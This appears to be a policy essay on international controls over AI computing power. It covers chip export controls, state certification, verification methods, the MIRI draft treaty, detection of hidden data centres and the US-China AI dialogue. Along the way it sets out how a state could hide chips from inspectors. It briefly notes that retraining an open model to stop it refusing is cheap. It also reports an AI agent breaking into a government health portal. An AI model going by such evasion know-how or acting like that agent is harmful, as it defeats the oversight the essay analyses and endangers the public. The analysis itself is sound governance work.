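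The controls can also make a common rule harder to negotiate. An agreement on computing power would probably begin with each side declaring its chips. China would have to declare the smuggled ones, which would help American prosecutors find the sellers and show BIS which route to close next. A limit on training would also tend to preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, makes the related point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make chips harder to count, since counting is easiest when they all come from a few factories that inspectors can visit.

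On the other hand, Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement. That works only if Beijing believes the offer, because Beijing has little to gain from agreeing if it expects the controls to stay whatever it does.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system in which a country's trade depends on how well it regulates AI. They would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO), modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would work roughly like this:

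1. Member states agree on minimum standards. These could include licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator enforces them. A small state can ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.
3. The IAIO examines the state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and then certifies the state.
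4. Certified states ban imports of products that involve AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips to them.
5. In the strongest version, a state must adopt these trade limits to obtain its own certificate.

Licensed data centres would have to account for every chip they buy and turn away unlicensed AI companies. They would also have to report customers who train large models or use them for high-risk purposes. The Malaysian government would then know who was importing chips.

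Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states, and the US aviation regulator can bar all of a country's airlines if that country falls short of the organisation's standards, so every airline there wants a competent regulator at home. A Malaysian data-centre company with foreign customers would want one for the same reason. Certifying states rather than companies also lets a company deal mostly with its own government's inspectors, so its technical secrets are less likely to reach a rival country.

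The fifth step addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that punishing a violator takes political will. Under this proposal, each member's law already provides for the punishment, so a government would need political will to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

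Losing access to foreign markets would hurt Singapore or Malaysia badly, but China less, because it has a huge home market and makes some of its own chips. Trager and colleagues also expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, since governments restrict them for other reasons. China could therefore meet every standard and still not get the chips it wants, which removes much of its incentive to comply.

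The import ban would be hard to apply to software. Customs officers can stop a crate of servers, but an open-weight model can be downloaded without passing through customs, and an importer may not know which AI was used to design a product. A trade ban would not affect a criminal group that runs its own server, because the group exports nothing, and a threshold of 1,000 chips would also exclude it.

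Some states might also use the IAIO's inspections to learn about a rival's best companies, and if one large market left the scheme, others could follow. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. It suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and let others join later. That seems realistic for countries that already cooperate, but without China the scheme would not cover the largest known market in smuggled chips.

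### What inspectors would have to check

Governments are unlikely to limit something as valuable as AI if they can't tell whether others are doing the same. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. For an agreement on computing power, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: making sure chips at monitored sites are used within the rules, making sure new chips go only to such sites, and finding chips that are already hidden.

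Each country would first declare its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would visit to compare serial numbers with the declaration. Production records provide a separate check, because every accelerator needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and very few companies supply either. Suppose a chip designer received eight million memory stacks and declared 600,000 chips that use eight stacks each. Those chips account for 4.8 million stacks, so inspectors would ask about the other 3.2 million, enough for 400,000 more chips.

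Such records are reliable only if they name the real customers. TSMC's books would have shown the 2.9 million dies that ended up with Huawei, but under another customer's name. Inspectors would also need access to SMIC and CXMT, since production records from Taiwan and South Korea do not cover chips that China makes itself.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are technically solvable, because in the worst case governments could cut the power to a monitored site or halt chip production. But they leave out legal and commercial obstacles and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those obstacles could easily stop an agreement before the technical limits matter.

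*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification. One is on the chip, and the others use equipment outside the chip or rely on people. The mechanisms include network taps, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, and re-running part of a declared workload to see whether the result matches. Several layers are better than one because anyone cheating has to defeat all of them. If each of three methods had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But methods can share a weakness, because a government that controls access to a site could both interfere with the sensors and intimidate the staff.

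### The MIRI draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would therefore halt the development of more capable general AI, which goes much further than requiring safety checks. They accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

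The United States and China would lead the coalition, and its council would decide by consensus. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make these limits enforceable, the draft requires every cluster with more computing power than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the total for 16 H100s), to be in a declared and monitored facility.

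The agreement would also cover existing chips. Governments would have 120 days to find all clusters above the threshold, move them to declared sites and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for new, tracked chips to outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

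The threshold of 16 is a compromise. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them, and training on them is slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10²² operations would take 16 H100s about a week, which assumes nearly their full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, which is more typical, 10²² operations would take 18 days and 10²⁴ would take five years.

Sixteen H100s are plenty for inference, however. A server with eight H100s or H200s is below both limits, though one with eight B300s is above them, so its owner could keep an H100 or H200 server in an office and run Mistral's Large 4 on it. Models whose weights are already public can't be recalled, so the draft bans only retraining them with more than 10²³ operations. Retraining a model to stop it refusing requests takes far less. At six operations per active parameter and token, retraining Kimi K2.5 on ten million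 tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about one 50,000th of the limit. Scher and colleagues write that their framework focuses on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

The threshold would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years, 16 H100e could do what 432 could do at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. Many scientists would probably find this harder to accept than the limits on chips.

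### Finding an undeclared site

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so it needs a large power supply and large cooling equipment, and outsiders can look for both. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten, except that the power figure for 100,000 H100s comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The last column shows how long each site, running at 40% of its rated speed, would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft.

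| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Not estimated | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 1 month |
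| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10 months |

The computers in a site with 10,000 H100e fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100e has no such towers, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In tests that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Their conclusion that 10,000 H100e is roughly the limit of reliable detection depends heavily on this very small sample.

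Electricity records are less distinctive, because a steady load of 10 MW could also come from a factory, a large hospital or a Bitcoin mine. Foreign inspectors would also need the utility's help to see the records. A government could instead generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so in three years a site with the same computing power might draw only a quarter as much electricity.

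Construction also leaves traces. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examined whether someone could hide AI chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s under the sea. Doing so would be feasible only in demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain, and one in an ordinary industrial building easier still, because lorries and staff come and go there without anyone noticing.

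*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors can also track purchases of the equipment data centres need. It warns that a country could hide chips inside a declared data centre, in a secret room or among the declared servers, or move them during an inspection. Satellites would not detect this, because the building is expected to use power. Staff would be the best source of information in such a case, and a large site needs many of them.

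The limit of roughly 10,000 H100e applies to sites that nobody is deliberately hiding. For hidden sites, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They also use sales records to set a rough upper bound. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips sold (apparently counted in H100e) to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which leaves around a million untraced. That is a loose limit on the size of one site, because a million H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, and their power use and heat would probably expose them long before anyone finished checking the sales records.

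Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how long a site could stay hidden. Finding it within a few months might not be enough to enforce a ban on training. A secret site with 10,000 H100e could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in three days, and its operators could then copy the weights elsewhere. Training a model as strong as the best of 2026 would take far more computing power, which would give inspectors more time. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than published research suggests.

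At the same power per chip, a campus drawing one gigawatt would hold about 770,000 H100s. Nobody could keep it secret for long, but finding out what it runs would be difficult and would require inspectors or sensors inside. An inspector could examine a server with eight H100s in an afternoon, but finding it would be hard, because it draws only about as much power as a few electric ovens and no satellite or electricity meter will pick it out. A single rack of 72 B200s, at about 180 H100e, is more than ten times the MIRI draft's threshold and still far too small to see from above. Enforcing the draft below about 1,000 H100e would therefore depend almost entirely on sales records and informers.

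### The US and Chinese dialogue

Diplomacy is much less ambitious than any of these proposals. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but kept the term "artificial intelligence" and said only that it respected the American wording.

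InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. As announced, neither part limits anyone's chips or training.

The most promising subject is one where the two governments want the same thing. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed AI agents that go out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026). Both dangers can come from hardware outside either government's rules. Arab48 also reports that President Trump opposed new regulation that might slow AI development, so the United States would have trouble promising China safety rules that it doesn't want at home.

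*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying in November that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. About a week later, BIS's rule on remote access took effect. BIS says Bessent's department helped write it. A government can reasonably negotiate and tighten its controls at the same time, but Chinese negotiators now have to judge whether American questions about their data centres are meant to improve safety or to prepare the next restriction.

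Experts who spoke to VOA doubted that the talks would lead to comprehensive rules. McGuire thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be one trigger for a warning. Australia says it has already had a similar incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal.

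### Defences that assume some chips stay hidden

Even the MIRI draft would leave single servers and already downloaded open-weight models in private hands. Any agreement now on offer will therefore leave some computing power without safety gating. Hospitals, software companies and health agencies need defences that still work when an attacker has a capable model and no provider is monitoring its use.

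Such defences add to the effect of controls on chips. In the earlier example, 82,500 private deployments each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a serious misuse. Removing 90% of the deployments lowers the chance of at least one misuse from nearly 100% to 56%. Stopping 90% of the attempts instead has the same effect, and doing both lowers the chance to 8%. The defences also protect against servers that nobody has found, which no export rule can do.

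The main defence against cyberattacks is to fix weaknesses before attackers use them. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, so the time between publishing a fix and installing it now matters more. Automatic updates shorten that time. A hospital that also keeps offline backups can recover from a successful attack, whatever hardware the attacker used.

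Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as advice from a model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and find out who is buying. But a customer refused by one company can go to another that doesn't check, a weakness much like that of export controls. Monitoring for unusual infections and the ability to produce tests and vaccines quickly would still help if screening failed.

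Scher and colleagues object that defence alone isn't enough, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that nobody can afford to defend against them. Even where the defender eventually wins, as may happen with computer networks, attackers could have capable AI for some time before defenders have secured everything. This is a good argument, but their own treaty also needs defences because it doesn't cover the small servers.

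Responding to incidents will be harder when the model runs on private hardware. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. If the attack comes from a server in someone's office, there is no AI company to report it. The first warning would have to come from the victim, perhaps a hospital whose systems have stopped working. The victim's government would then need people who can tell whether an AI agent was responsible and whether it is still attacking others.
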